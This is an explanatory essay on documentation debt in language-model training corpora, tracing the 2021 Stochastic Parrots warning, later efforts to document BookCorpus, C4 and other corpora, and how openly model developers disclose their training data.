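# Documentation debt: the 2021 warning about training data too large to document

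## The 2021 warning and the documentation practices behind it

A dataset has documentation debt when nobody documented it while it was being made and it is now too large to document. The term comes from software engineering. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) applied it to the text used to train language models, and advised developers to collect no more text than they could afford to document.

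A language model is a program that learns to predict a missing or following word from the words around it. The collection of text from which it learns is its training corpus, and for large models most of that text comes from the web. A crawler follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Common Crawl, a public archive of scraped pages, holds petabytes of such material. Developers filter the archive, dropping pages that a rule or a classifier marks as junk, and then delete duplicates, since the same text often turns up at many addresses. What remains is still very large. Bender and colleagues listed twelve models with the size of their training data, of which these six show the trend:

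| Year | Model | Parameters | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | BERT | 340 million | 16 GB |
| 2019 | RoBERTa | 355 million | 161 GB |
| 2019 | MegatronLM | 8.3 billion | 174 GB |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 570 GB |
| 2020 | T5-11B | 11 billion | 745 GB |
| 2021 | Switch-C | 1.57 trillion | 745 GB |

The training text grew about 47-fold from BERT to T5. The growth was uneven, as three other models on the list still used 16 GB. The list has only a dash in the data column for GShard, a Google model with 600 billion parameters. Assuming six bytes per English word and 250 words a minute, a person reading as a full-time job would need about ninety years to read BERT's corpus and more than four thousand to read T5's.

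The paper was well known before it appeared. In late 2020, Google asked for it to be retracted or for employees' names to be removed. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led the company's Ethical AI team, and according to Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*, Google fired both from those roles or declared that they had resigned. The published version credits four authors, one under the pseudonym Shmargaret Shmitchell, and mentions seven contributors. Bender (2021) later named all seven in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, a set of lecture slides.

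### Two forms for describing a dataset

Bender and Gebru had each already proposed a way to document data, and the 2021 argument leans on both proposals.

In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, Bender and Friedman (2018) designed their form for language datasets, which are collections of speech or writing along with any labels people have added. They worried that a system trained on one group's language often works badly for another's. They imagined a hospital in Abuja that adopts an American program for spotting disease outbreaks from tweets. The component that identifies a tweet's language was trained only on edited US and British English, so it discards most local tweets as "not English". If the program had come with a description of its training data, the hospital's staff could have seen the mismatch before installing it.

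A data statement has nine headings: curation rationale, language variety, speaker demographic, annotator demographic (annotators are the people who add labels), speech situation, text characteristics, recording quality, other, and a provenance appendix for datasets built from older ones. The writer explains which texts the curators chose and why, the speakers' ages and native languages, and whether they spoke spontaneously or from a script. Bender and Friedman estimate that writing a statement takes two to three hours once the information has been gathered. The form has since grown, and *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (McMillan-Major and Bender, 2024) lists seventeen headings, including preprocessing, limitations, distribution and maintenance.

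Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) intended *Datasheets for Datasets* for all kinds of machine-learning datasets, including images and tables as well as text. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where each component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Their seven headings follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing (with cleaning and labeling), uses, distribution and maintenance. The first question is "For what purpose was the dataset created?" Others concern whether the data are a sample of a larger set, and whether the people in the data consented to its collection and use. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counts more than fifty questions in all.

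Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to read every question on the datasheet before collecting anything, because the answers might change what they collected. They also opposed automating the datasheet, because filling it in was meant to make the creators reflect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends datasheets and would bar any training dataset without one from an organisation's registry.

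Both proposals fit scraped data poorly, as their authors acknowledged. Gebru and colleagues noted that someone who assembles a dataset from websites may have no way to ask for consent or to learn who the writers were. Bender and Friedman met this problem when they wrote a retrospective data statement for about 19,000 tweets that other researchers had labelled for hate speech. Even with the curator's help, they could only estimate the ages and native languages of the people behind more than 1,500 accounts, and they had no direct information about gender. They still thought such statements were worth having, despite the gaps. The labour involved was another difficulty. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* contains full datasheets for only three popular datasets and uses a shorter "data brief" for the rest, because the full form did not scale to a wide effort with limited resources.

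### From web text to documentation debt

The fourth section of *Stochastic Parrots* argues that a corpus drawn from the whole web need not represent people broadly. Bender and colleagues followed text from its writers to the finished corpus and found that people were excluded at several stages. Internet access favours the young and people in rich countries. Some who do get online are harassed, and the paper cites an ethnographic study of Twitter that recorded cases in which users who received death threats lost their accounts while the senders kept theirs. Crawlers that follow links are also less likely to reach some writers, such as older bloggers who discuss ageism, because their blogs have fewer incoming links than other sites.

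OpenAI built GPT-2's corpus from pages that Reddit users had linked to. A 2016 Pew Research Center survey found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29, but the people who chose the links may differ from those who wrote the pages. Surveys of Wikipedia contributors, who do write the text, found that 8.8 to 15% were women or girls. Together, these figures make it likely that the corpus is skewed, but they don't show by how much because they don't measure the text itself.

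Filtering removes still more. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to keep the Common Crawl documents that most resembled material it already trusted, such as pages linked from Reddit. The classifier reportedly worked well at removing unintelligible pages, but nobody had measured what else it removed. Google filtered its Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, known as C4, with a blocklist, which drops every page containing any word on a fixed list. The list had about 400 entries, most of them related to sex. Bender and colleagues expected the filter to suppress pages by and for LGBTQ people along with the pornography, since a single word like "twink" is enough to remove a page. Other researchers measured the effect later in 2021.

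A corpus also captures language only up to the time it was collected. Movements such as Black Lives Matter change how people write about events, including past ones, but a model trained on earlier text keeps reproducing the earlier framing. Bender and colleagues called this "value-lock" and doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain often enough to avoid it.

Bender and colleagues thought audits valuable but gave several reasons why testing a finished model, rather than examining its corpus, cannot uncover every risk. Auditors rely on automatic scorers that are themselves biased. Perspective API, a toxicity classifier, for example, tends to give higher toxicity scores to sentences that merely mention marginalised groups. Auditors must also decide in advance which groups to check, and most start from the protected categories of American law, so they miss prejudices against other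 groups in other countries. People also disagree about what counts as harmful, and their views change, as views of sexual harassment did after #MeToo, so no test can neutrally certify that a model is safe.

The point about categories matters most for documentation, because inspecting the data might reveal things that no auditor of the model had thought to test for. The paper cites researchers who examined GPT-2's training data and found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned. They could count these only because someone had already judged the sites and banned the forums. People who inspect data also bring their own categories, so documentation reduces the auditors' problem but doesn't remove it.

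Bender and colleagues concluded that developers who rely on ever larger datasets risk ending up with ones that are "both undocumented and too large to document post hoc". Without documentation, they argued, nobody can study the data to reduce known problems or discover others, and people harmed by a model have no recourse. Bender and colleagues recommended budgeting for documentation when planning a dataset, and said developers should "only collect as much data as can be thoroughly documented within that budget". In her slides, Bender gives the same rule as the answer to "How big is too big?" The limit depends on the money and staff available, so the rule sets no fixed size in gigabytes.

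### What the word "debt" carries over from software

A footnote to the definition cites *A Case Study on Effectively Identifying Technical Debt* (Zazworka, Spínola and colleagues, 2013) for the same notion applied to code. Technical debt is work that programmers put off to finish sooner, at the risk of more work later. Documentation debt is technical debt in the form of missing, outdated or incomplete documentation. Each debt has a principal, which is the work needed to fix the fault, and interest, which Zazworka and colleagues split into the probability that the fault will cause extra work and the amount of that extra work.

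They tried the scheme at a small software company in Rio de Janeiro, where they asked a team of five to list the worst debts in a 25,000-line web application and then compared the answers with the output of automatic tools. The team reported 21 items. The tools located all the files with known defects and some of those with design faults, but none of the documentation debt. One small application is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the view of Gebru and colleagues that people have to do this work themselves.

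The analogy mostly holds. A developer who skips documentation gets a corpus sooner but may face problems later. The missing documentation may do no harm for years, until someone needs to know whether the corpus contains medical records.

The debt metaphor starts to fail when it comes to repayment. Zazworka and colleagues count adding missing documentation among the ordinary repairs, and suggest that its cost may be easier to estimate than that of restructuring complex code. Under the 2021 definition, the debt is too large to repay from the outset, which is closer to insolvency than to debt. Programmers who neglect their documentation also mostly make trouble for themselves and their successors, whereas the harms that worried Bender and colleagues fall on readers and on groups the text demeans, who had no part in creating the debt.

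Undocumented data also differs from undocumented code in what people can recover later. A programmer can usually work out what code does by rereading it, but nobody can work out the age of a web page's author by rereading the page. Even the small set of 19,000 tweets had this problem. The phrase "too large to document" therefore combines two obstacles. The work of finding out what a corpus contains grows with its size, but facts about its writers are lost at any size if nobody collected them. Builders can easily record other facts at any size, such as the crawl dates, the filters and the reasons for choosing a source, if they do so at the time.

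### The case for a cap on size

Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Web corpora over-represent some groups and views, and filters alter the mixture in ways that nobody has measured.
2. Models trained on such corpora reproduce these faults, and people come to harm.
3. Audits of a finished model find only the faults that auditors think to look for.
4. Reducing the harm, and holding anyone to account for it, therefore requires documentation of the data.
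5. Past a certain size, nobody can supply that documentation afterward.
6. Developers should therefore pay for documentation from the start, and collect only as much as they can document.

Premise 5 has the least support. Bender and colleagues report no failed attempt to document a large corpus, and Bender and Friedman had been fairly hopeful about retrospective documentation. The premises make a good case for the first part of the conclusion, documenting from the start. The second part, a cap on size, also requires showing that developers cannot simply enlarge the budget and that any performance lost by using a smaller corpus matters less than the harm prevented.

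The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg made a related complaint in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (Goldberg, 2021), within days of the final version's release. He endorsed the section on data as important reading but argued that it shows only that size does not guarantee diversity or quality, not that a large amount of good data is worse than a small amount. This is right about most of the section, where the complaints are about how text is selected and would apply equally to a badly chosen small corpus. But it does not address the documentation argument, the only one in which size itself is the problem. A larger corpus is harder to check, so people may be unable to establish its quality even when it is as good as a smaller one.

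A more serious objection is that the cap would have ruled out the corpora behind today's capable models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 570 GB of data without first documenting it to anything like the standard of a datasheet, and developers have since used far larger corpora. If they had followed the cap, the benefits of those models would have come later or perhaps not at all.

Bender and colleagues anticipated a version of this when they asked whether backing away from ever larger models would sacrifice benefits to marginalised people, using automatic captioning for deaf and hard-of-hearing people as the test case. They answered that the success of large models does not make them the only effective path, and that speakers of most of the world's languages cannot wait for terabytes of text. If large models did prove critical for captioning, they would treat this as a dual-use problem, keeping the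 models for that purpose and limiting the harm by other means, such as watermarks on synthetic text or regulation. They would probably add that the benefits and harms go to different people, a point they emphasise when discussing energy use.

This reply was reasonable about captioning but has held up poorly as a claim about general ability, because it relies on an alternative route that nobody had demonstrated, and the capable models that followed were trained on larger corpora. The concession about dual use also weakens the argument considerably, since it allows that a benefit can be large enough to justify a model the rule would have forbidden.

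The strength of the objection depends on what "thoroughly" means. If it means that people must read the text, the cap would have excluded nearly every model on the paper's own list, since even BERT's training data would take ninety years to read, which is more than most projects could pay for. If it means a datasheet supported by samples and counts, the cost rises slowly with size, and a company that can train a model with 175 billion parameters can afford it. When Bender and colleagues call for "thorough documentation", they ask for an account of why the data was selected and how it was collected. A datasheet can record both, which favours the second reading. But that reading undermines premise 5, because a corpus that samples and counts can describe is not too large to document after the fact.

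## Attempts to document existing corpora, from 2021

The least supported claim in the 2021 argument was that nobody can document a corpus above a certain size after it has been built. Within months, researchers were testing this claim by documenting corpora that other people had built.

### BookCorpus

BookCorpus is a collection of free, self-published books that researchers in Toronto and at MIT scraped from the ebook site Smashwords to help a program match films with the novels they were based on. Google later trained BERT on it, and OpenAI used it for its GPT models. Its makers had described it in one paragraph and six summary statistics, including a count of 11,038 books. In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) wrote the missing datasheet by working through every question on the form that Gebru and colleagues had proposed.

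Bandy and Vincent first had difficulty getting the files. The makers of BookCorpus had stopped distributing it and, on their website, told visitors to collect their own version from Smashwords. Bandy and Vincent could download the original only through a security hole, which they reported. They still couldn't be sure Google had used the same files for BERT.

Bandy and Vincent counted and compared the files and found at most 7,185 different books, 2,930 of which appeared more than once. Many books had probably lost part of their text, since 98 files were empty and 655 fell short of the 20,000-word minimum the makers had set. Copyright notices were common. One sentence forbidding redistribution for any purpose appeared 111 times, and a similar one appeared 109 times. Of the 2,680 books they could match to current listings, 406 were no longer free.

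Bandy and Vincent answered "Unknown" to the questions of who had collected the books, when, and whether anyone had kept the raw files. They couldn't fully explain why the separate book files held 170 million fewer words than the merged text. They estimated that the books had about 3,490 authors, but they calculated this from 7,815 books instead of 7,185, and the figure should be nearer 3,200. Nobody had obtained the authors' consent, and one author had told *The Guardian* that "it didn't even occur to me that a machine could read my book".

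Two people documented BookCorpus, so despite the paper's title, it was not too large to document. The gaps in their datasheet concern facts that nobody had recorded, so the case supports documenting datasets from the start but not capping their size.

### C4 at three levels

C4, which Google filtered from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, is harder to document. It contains 365 million documents, each the text of one web page, and 156 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Google had published scripts for recreating C4, but running them cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) put a copy online for anyone to download and, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, described it at three levels: the metadata, the text itself, and the text that the filters had removed.

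The largest source in the corpus by tokens was Google's patent site, ahead of Wikipedia and the major newspapers. More than a tenth of its patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so up to that share had been machine-translated. Some of the older patents had also been through error-prone scanning software. American military websites contributed 34 million tokens.

Questions about the writers were much harder to answer, since scraped pages rarely include the details needed for a data statement, and often lack even a reliable date of writing. Dodge and colleagues therefore used proxies. They used the day the Internet Archive first saved a page as its date, although this may be months late and is available for only about 65% of the addresses. They used the server's location as the country, although many sites rent space in data centres abroad. By this measure, 51.3%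 of the pages came from the United States, and India had only 3.4% as many, despite its tens of millions of English speakers. They did not try to infer who individual authors were, which they considered infeasible and ethically questionable.

The researchers searched the text of C4 for benchmark contamination. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions for comparing models, and a model trained on the questions may score well from memory. In tests where a model must write something, such as a summary, between 1.87% and 24.88% of the reference answers appeared in C4 word for word. In tests of language understanding, between 1.8% and 53.6% of the questions or passages appeared, depending on the test. The highest figure was for sentences that the makers of one test had taken from Wikipedia.

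The third level matters most for the 2021 argument, because Bender and colleagues had predicted that C4's blocklist filter would remove harmless pages by and about minorities. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without the blocklist and compared the two versions. The filter had removed about 30 million of 395 million pages (8%), which contained 21% of the tokens, presumably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues then sorted a sample of 100,000 removed pages into clusters by topic, and only 31% fell into clusters that were largely sexual. Other clusters were about medicine, science, law or politics.

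To measure the blocklist's effect on dialects, they ran a program that estimates which variety of English a text is written in. The blocklist had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07% of documents in the finished corpus. They also checked mentions of 22 identities across gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and found that words for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", were the most strongly associated with removal. They read 50 of the removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual.

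These results support the prediction, though fifty documents is a small sample. The dialect program was trained on tweets, and if it treats some of the listed words as signs of African American English, part of the gap comes from the program. But it would have to be badly wrong to account for the whole gap between 42% and 6%.

Dodge and colleagues could measure what the filters had removed from C4 only because Google had published its filtering rules and Common Crawl had kept the unfiltered pages. They left some work undone, including any count of the personal information or copyrighted text in the corpus. Still, the team of eight described a corpus too large for anyone to read and found faults that its builders had not reported.

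### What sampling can and cannot find

Reading C4 at one minute a document would take about 6.1 million hours, or 3,000 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year, so a corpus of this size can contain material that no one has noticed.

However large a corpus is, a random sample can document its common features with a small fraction of this work. Reading 1,000 documents takes 17 hours. If 10% of them are advertisements, the share in the whole corpus is very probably between 8% and 12%. A sample of the same size would be about as precise for a corpus a hundred times larger, because precision depends almost entirely on the number of documents read.

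Rare content is harder to find by sampling. If a kind of content occurs once in a million documents, the chance of missing it in *n* random documents is (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* reaches about 3 million. A reader would therefore need 25 years of full-time work for a 95% chance of finding even one example, although C4 would contain about 365.

The image dataset LAION-5B is a real example. The German nonprofit LAION released it in 2022 as a list of nearly six billion image links with captions. Developers trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on part of it. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to suspected child sexual abuse material, and outside checks confirmed about a thousand of them. LAION withdrew the dataset that month.

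The confirmed cases amount to roughly one entry in six million, so a random sample would have needed about 17 million images for a 95% chance of including one. Thiel found them by comparing likely entries with databases of known abuse images. They could be found after the dataset's release, but only by someone who thought to look for them and had the means to recognise them. By the time Thiel did so, the dataset had been public for well over a year, and developers had already trained models on it.

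### Counting and searching whole corpora

Computers can examine every document, so sampling is not a problem for anything that a program can recognise. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built tools for counting and searching, and applied them to ten corpora totalling 35 terabytes. The counting tool splits a corpus into parts, counts the items in each part and adds up the results. When there are too many different items to hold in memory, such as every sequence of ten words, it stores short codes instead, which can cause occasional errors. The search tool uses an index of the documents in which each word appears.

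About half of the documents in RedPajama, an open copy of the data behind Meta's first LLaMA model, were duplicates. The English part of a multilingual version of C4 contained an estimated 201 million email addresses and 4 billion phone numbers. The phone figure is unreliable, since a third of the matches that Elazar and colleagues checked by hand were not phone numbers. Whether patents are the top source in C4 depends on the unit of measurement. By number of pages, the top site is that of *The New York Times*, with less than 0.05% of the total.

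Some counts revealed things that nobody had thought to look for. Elazar and colleagues plotted the lengths of the documents in each corpus, expecting a smooth curve, and investigated the spikes. Nearly 1% of the documents in the Pile, another open corpus, were exactly 8,194 characters long because they came from a set of mathematics exercises that had been cut to that length. In C4, spikes came from thousands of near-identical pages built from templates, such as those of a phone-number lookup site. These findings support the view of Bender and colleagues that inspecting data can turn up what a test of the finished model would miss, but they also show that the inspection can come after the corpus is built.

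Searching a corpus now takes far fewer resources than it did. The main method is to sort every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that starts there. Every occurrence of a phrase then sits in one block, which a program can find quickly, like a word in a dictionary, but the index is several times larger than the corpus. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, used a compressed version that takes up only 44% of the corpus's size. They indexed 46 terabytes of text in 50 days on a single machine, and estimated that all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days, or 19 hours on 1,500 machines. They also found that 27.7% of the questions they sampled from MMLU, one of the most widely used benchmarks, appeared almost in full in DCLM-baseline, a large filtered corpus.

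*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) used an index of this kind to connect the answers of the OLMo models, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, to their training data. The tool finds long and unusual word sequences in an answer that also occur in the training data, and displays the documents that contain them. It searches 3.2 billion documents in about 4.5 seconds. These documents contain 4.6 trillion tokens, about thirty times as many as C4.

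Both systems find only exact matches, so they miss paraphrases and lightly edited code. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that *OLMoTrace* performed poorly on longer stretches of code once variables had been renamed. Liu and colleagues also warn that a match does not show that the document caused the answer. And users can search for a phrase only if they already have one in mind.

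### Labelling documents with language models

Language models can now read the documents, though only roughly. Developers usually have a large model label a sample, train a much smaller model to imitate those labels, and run the smaller model on the whole corpus. *Organize the Web* (2025) used this method to sort web pages by topic and format. Model developers have since applied its labels to their own data, including the 7.75 billion documents described in *K2-Horizon* (2026). For *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), the company Essential AI labelled 23.6 billion documents in twelve categories, including subject, type of page and depth of reasoning, which took about a week on 512 chips.

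In *propella-1*, Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) published labels for three billion documents on 18 properties, including commercial bias, safety and the presence of personal information. In one run they labelled about 500 million documents in three and a half hours on 3,936 chips. At that rate, they could have labelled C4 in an afternoon, whereas reading it would take 3,000 person-years.

The labels are less reliable than a careful reader's. Idahl and colleagues checked their labels against those of a stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, and acknowledge that the two models may share mistakes that a human check would expose. Essential AI also compared its labels with those of other models. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, its small model averaged 0.71 but scored only 0.27 on spotting remnants of web-page code.

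Errors like these matter little when estimating the share of sports pages, but a great deal when searching for rare content. In the earlier illustration, a labeller that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages would flag 3.65 million pages of C4 along with the 365 being sought. Reading the flagged pages would take about 30 person-years, a hundredth of the original task but still more than most projects can spare.

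In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had an AI agent explore 26.5 million Slovak web documents without telling it what problems to expect. The documents came from FineWeb2, whose makers applied the same filters to more than a thousand languages and could not check each language individually. In three runs, which cost between $2.21 and $2.84 each, the agent found seven suspicious groups of documents, and a native speaker's labels supported six of them. The largest was a network of 1.4 million machine-generated pages, 5.3% of the corpus, which had passed every filter.

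A simpler method did slightly better. Šuppa and colleagues also showed the same model 300 documents whose language the filtering software had been least sure of. This cost $1.03 and yielded four confirmed problems, compared with two or three for each run of the agent. The result fits the sampling calculation, since 300 random documents would include about 16 from the big network. Unlike the simpler method, the agent measured how common each problem was and wrote a reusable test for it. Nobody knows how many problems both methods missed.

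Together, these studies largely refute the claim that large corpora cannot be documented after they are assembled, if documenting means describing what the text contains. The cost per document has fallen so far that size is no longer the main obstacle, except for rare content that no program recognises reliably.

However, the facts that were missing for BookCorpus are still missing. None of the 12 categories in *Essential-Web v1.0* or the 18 in *propella-1* covers who wrote a page or whether that person agreed to its use. A model could be trained to detect copyright notices, but the absence of a notice is not consent. The text also contains no record of why a developer chose one source over another or set a filter at a particular threshold. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about their training data, likewise distinguishes access to the source data from knowledge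 of how developers curated it.

All of these methods also require a copy of the corpus, so even with the best tools of 2026, an outsider can document almost nothing about one that its owner keeps private. Bandy and Vincent got their copy through a security hole, and OLMoTrace works only for a provider that holds the model's full training data.

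## How model developers responded, from 2020

Outsiders had to document BookCorpus and C4 because their builders had recorded so little. Since 2020, groups that publish their corpora have kept fuller records, while most companies that sell models disclose little about their data, and some disclose less than they once did.

### Corpora published with their records

EleutherAI, a research collective, posted the Pile around the start of 2021, shortly before *Stochastic Parrots* appeared. The corpus holds 825 GiB of mostly English text in 22 components, including web pages, medical papers, court opinions, computer code and emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) complained that nobody who built a corpus for very large models had seriously documented it, and promised both a datasheet and a data statement for their own.

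They also measured things neither form covers, such as which words tend to appear near mentions of a religion or race. "Radical" often appeared with "Muslim", and the words most associated with phrases such as "black man" included "unarmed" and "criminal". Gao and colleagues excluded a few datasets but generally preferred documenting doubtful material to removing it. They argued that text unsuitable for one use may suit another, and that future models should be able to understand hateful writing without adopting its views. Bender and colleagues wanted the cost of documentation to limit how much text developers collect, whereas Gao and colleagues used documentation to justify keeping questionable text in a corpus larger than any whose size Bender and colleagues had listed.

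For each component, Gao and colleagues asked whether the text was public, whether its collection respected the host's terms of service, and whether its authors had agreed to such uses. They counted any doubt as a no, and found authors' consent for 12 of the 22 components. Books3, one of the other ten, held about 200,000 books from pirate sources, according to *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* (2023). Gao and colleagues had no metadata showing which individual texts were under copyright, so users who wanted to avoid them could only drop whole components.

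Because the Pile was public, other researchers could ask questions that its builders had not. Precel, McDonald and colleagues (2024) studied it in *A Canary in the AI Coal Mine*, partly because developers had made few other corpora available. They estimated that work by American Jews was over-represented in important training datasets by a factor of about 2 to 6.5. Bender and colleagues expected data inspection to produce unforeseen findings of this kind.

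BigScience, a year-long workshop with more than a thousand participants that began in May 2021, came closest to following the 2021 advice. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes the 1.6 terabytes of text the workshop assembled in 46 natural and 13 programming languages. Its co-authors include Angelina McMillan-Major, who also co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, and Margaret Mitchell. BigScience used the corpus to train BLOOM, a model about the size of GPT-3.

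For most of ROOTS, the organisers described sources before collecting any text. They ran events with groups such as Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages. Volunteers at these events added 252 entries to a shared catalogue, describing sources for their own languages. Other participants proposed websites, and the team retrieved the sites' pages from Common Crawl's archive. Each document had a field with enough information to trace it to its source.

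These methods supplied 62% of ROOTS, about a terabyte, more than T5's whole corpus. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a ready-made collection of Common Crawl text, which the team filtered with help from native speakers. Laurençon and colleagues added it partly because they feared BLOOM would be hard to compare with earlier models without it. So although the project was founded on careful documentation, it used more text than its volunteers had chosen and catalogued.

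The records also show faults in the corpus. ROOTS contains about 1,322 GB of text in Eurasian languages and 0.4 GB in African languages. A programming error limited its GitHub code to projects under one family of licences.

Later open corpora are much larger. In 2024, the Allen Institute for AI released three trillion tokens of English, about 19 times as many as C4, drawn from web pages, scientific papers, code, public-domain books, social media and encyclopedias. *Dolma* (2024) explains how the institute's researchers filtered the data and reports the experiments behind their choices. The institute also released its tools and trained its first OLMo models on the corpus. In March 2025, it reported that a later model, OLMo 2 32B, outscored OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini on a set of academic benchmarks, though neither was OpenAI's best model at the time.

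In 2025, two groups of developers gave more weight to permission when choosing training text. EleutherAI and its partners built the Common Pile from eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. Their 7-billion-parameter models roughly matched Meta's first two LLaMA models of that size, from 2023. Swiss universities trained Apertus on about 15 trillion tokens, after removing pages from websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even if they opted out after the pages were collected. Apertus performed well among models with published training data but trailed the leading closed models.

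The leading companies have far more computing power and staff than the developers of open models, so the gap between closed and open models does not show that documentation makes models worse. The Common Pile allows a fairer comparison, since its models and the early LLaMA models used similar amounts of computing power. The results suggest that restricting a corpus to openly licensed text does little harm to performance at that scale, but nobody has tried it with a model as large as the best commercial ones.

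### What companies disclosed, from GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI was fairly open about GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), its researchers listed five sources and how heavily they had used each:

| Source | Share of training mix | Tokens | Passes during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
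| Books1 | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

The last column shows how much OpenAI chose to use each dataset in training, which nobody could work out from the files alone. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the Wikipedia text more than three times over, on average, but on less than half of the Common Crawl text. In the model's public repository, it also posted a model card and statistics on every language in the data.

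In 2020, OpenAI described Books1 and Books2 only as "internet-based books corpora", although they made up about 16% of GPT-3's training mix. It had still not released them by 2023, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023).

In 2022, Meta released OPT, a family of models meant as an open counterpart to GPT-3, with a completed datasheet. Marone and Van Durme point out in *Data Portraits* (2023) that the datasheet describes the corpus as a filtered "union" of named datasets, and that Meta did not host the resulting corpus. Readers could look up the named datasets, but they could not inspect the text that remained after filtering or check the datasheet's answers against it.

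Meta also described its next model in detail. *LLaMA* (February 2023) lists each data source, including Books3, with its share of the training mix, its size on disk and the number of training passes over it.

A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the training data in only part of a sentence, which said that OpenAI had used public data, such as text from the internet, and data licensed from other companies. OpenAI did not disclose how it built the dataset, or the model's size, hardware or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to give further technical details to outside parties who could advise on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

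### Data scores in the 2025 transparency index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored companies on transparency if they make foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues judged 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators.

Twelve indicators cover how a company acquired its data, such as which datasets it used, what it licensed and how it paid the people who wrote new text. Five cover the data's properties: its size, languages and subjects, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether outsiders could rebuild it from the description. The companies averaged 31% on acquisition and 15% on properties.

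| Company | Model | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 58% | 40% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 17% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 8% | 0% |
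| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 0% | 0% |

These scores are low even though the test is lenient. Several indicators require companies to disclose only their five largest sources of a given kind, because companies had disclosed nothing when earlier editions required more. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all release their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, but the only property of the training data they disclosed was its size.

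The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index's 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also records a decline in transparency. The fall exaggerates how much companies changed, because Wan and colleagues made the test harder, keeping only nine indicators unchanged and adding 55 new ones, and scored some companies for the first time. Lower participation is better evidence of a retreat. Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to prepare a report, down from 74% a year earlier, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company that declined said its team was too busy.

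IBM's perfect score shows that a company can answer all 17 questions and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may want assurances about a model's data before building products on it, so it has more to gain from disclosure than a company with a popular chatbot. It also put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. A leading model costs much more, so IBM's example is weak evidence of how much OpenAI or Google would lose by being open.

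### Not knowing and not telling

A low score does not show whether a company has kept no records or has kept them private. Only a lack of records is documentation debt in the 2021 sense. A company with a complete private catalogue of its corpus could use it to find and fix faults, although people harmed by the model still could not check the catalogue.

Precel and colleagues call the debt "intentional and explicitly so", because developers purposely avoid releasing information about their data. The GPT-4 report is good evidence that developers withhold this information on purpose, but a developer that withholds it may have thorough records or none. Precel and colleagues also blame the field for putting a low priority on documenting web data before using it, and that choice is the one that creates documentation debt.

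A company's silence about a fact is easier to interpret when the company must know that fact. Developers count tokens to plan a training run, so the eight companies that did not disclose the size of their data were almost certainly withholding it. A company that licenses text has a contract naming the supplier, but only IBM disclosed its licensed sources, although other companies' licensing deals were widely reported. By contrast, no developer is likely to know the age or native language of everyone who wrote the pages in a web crawl.

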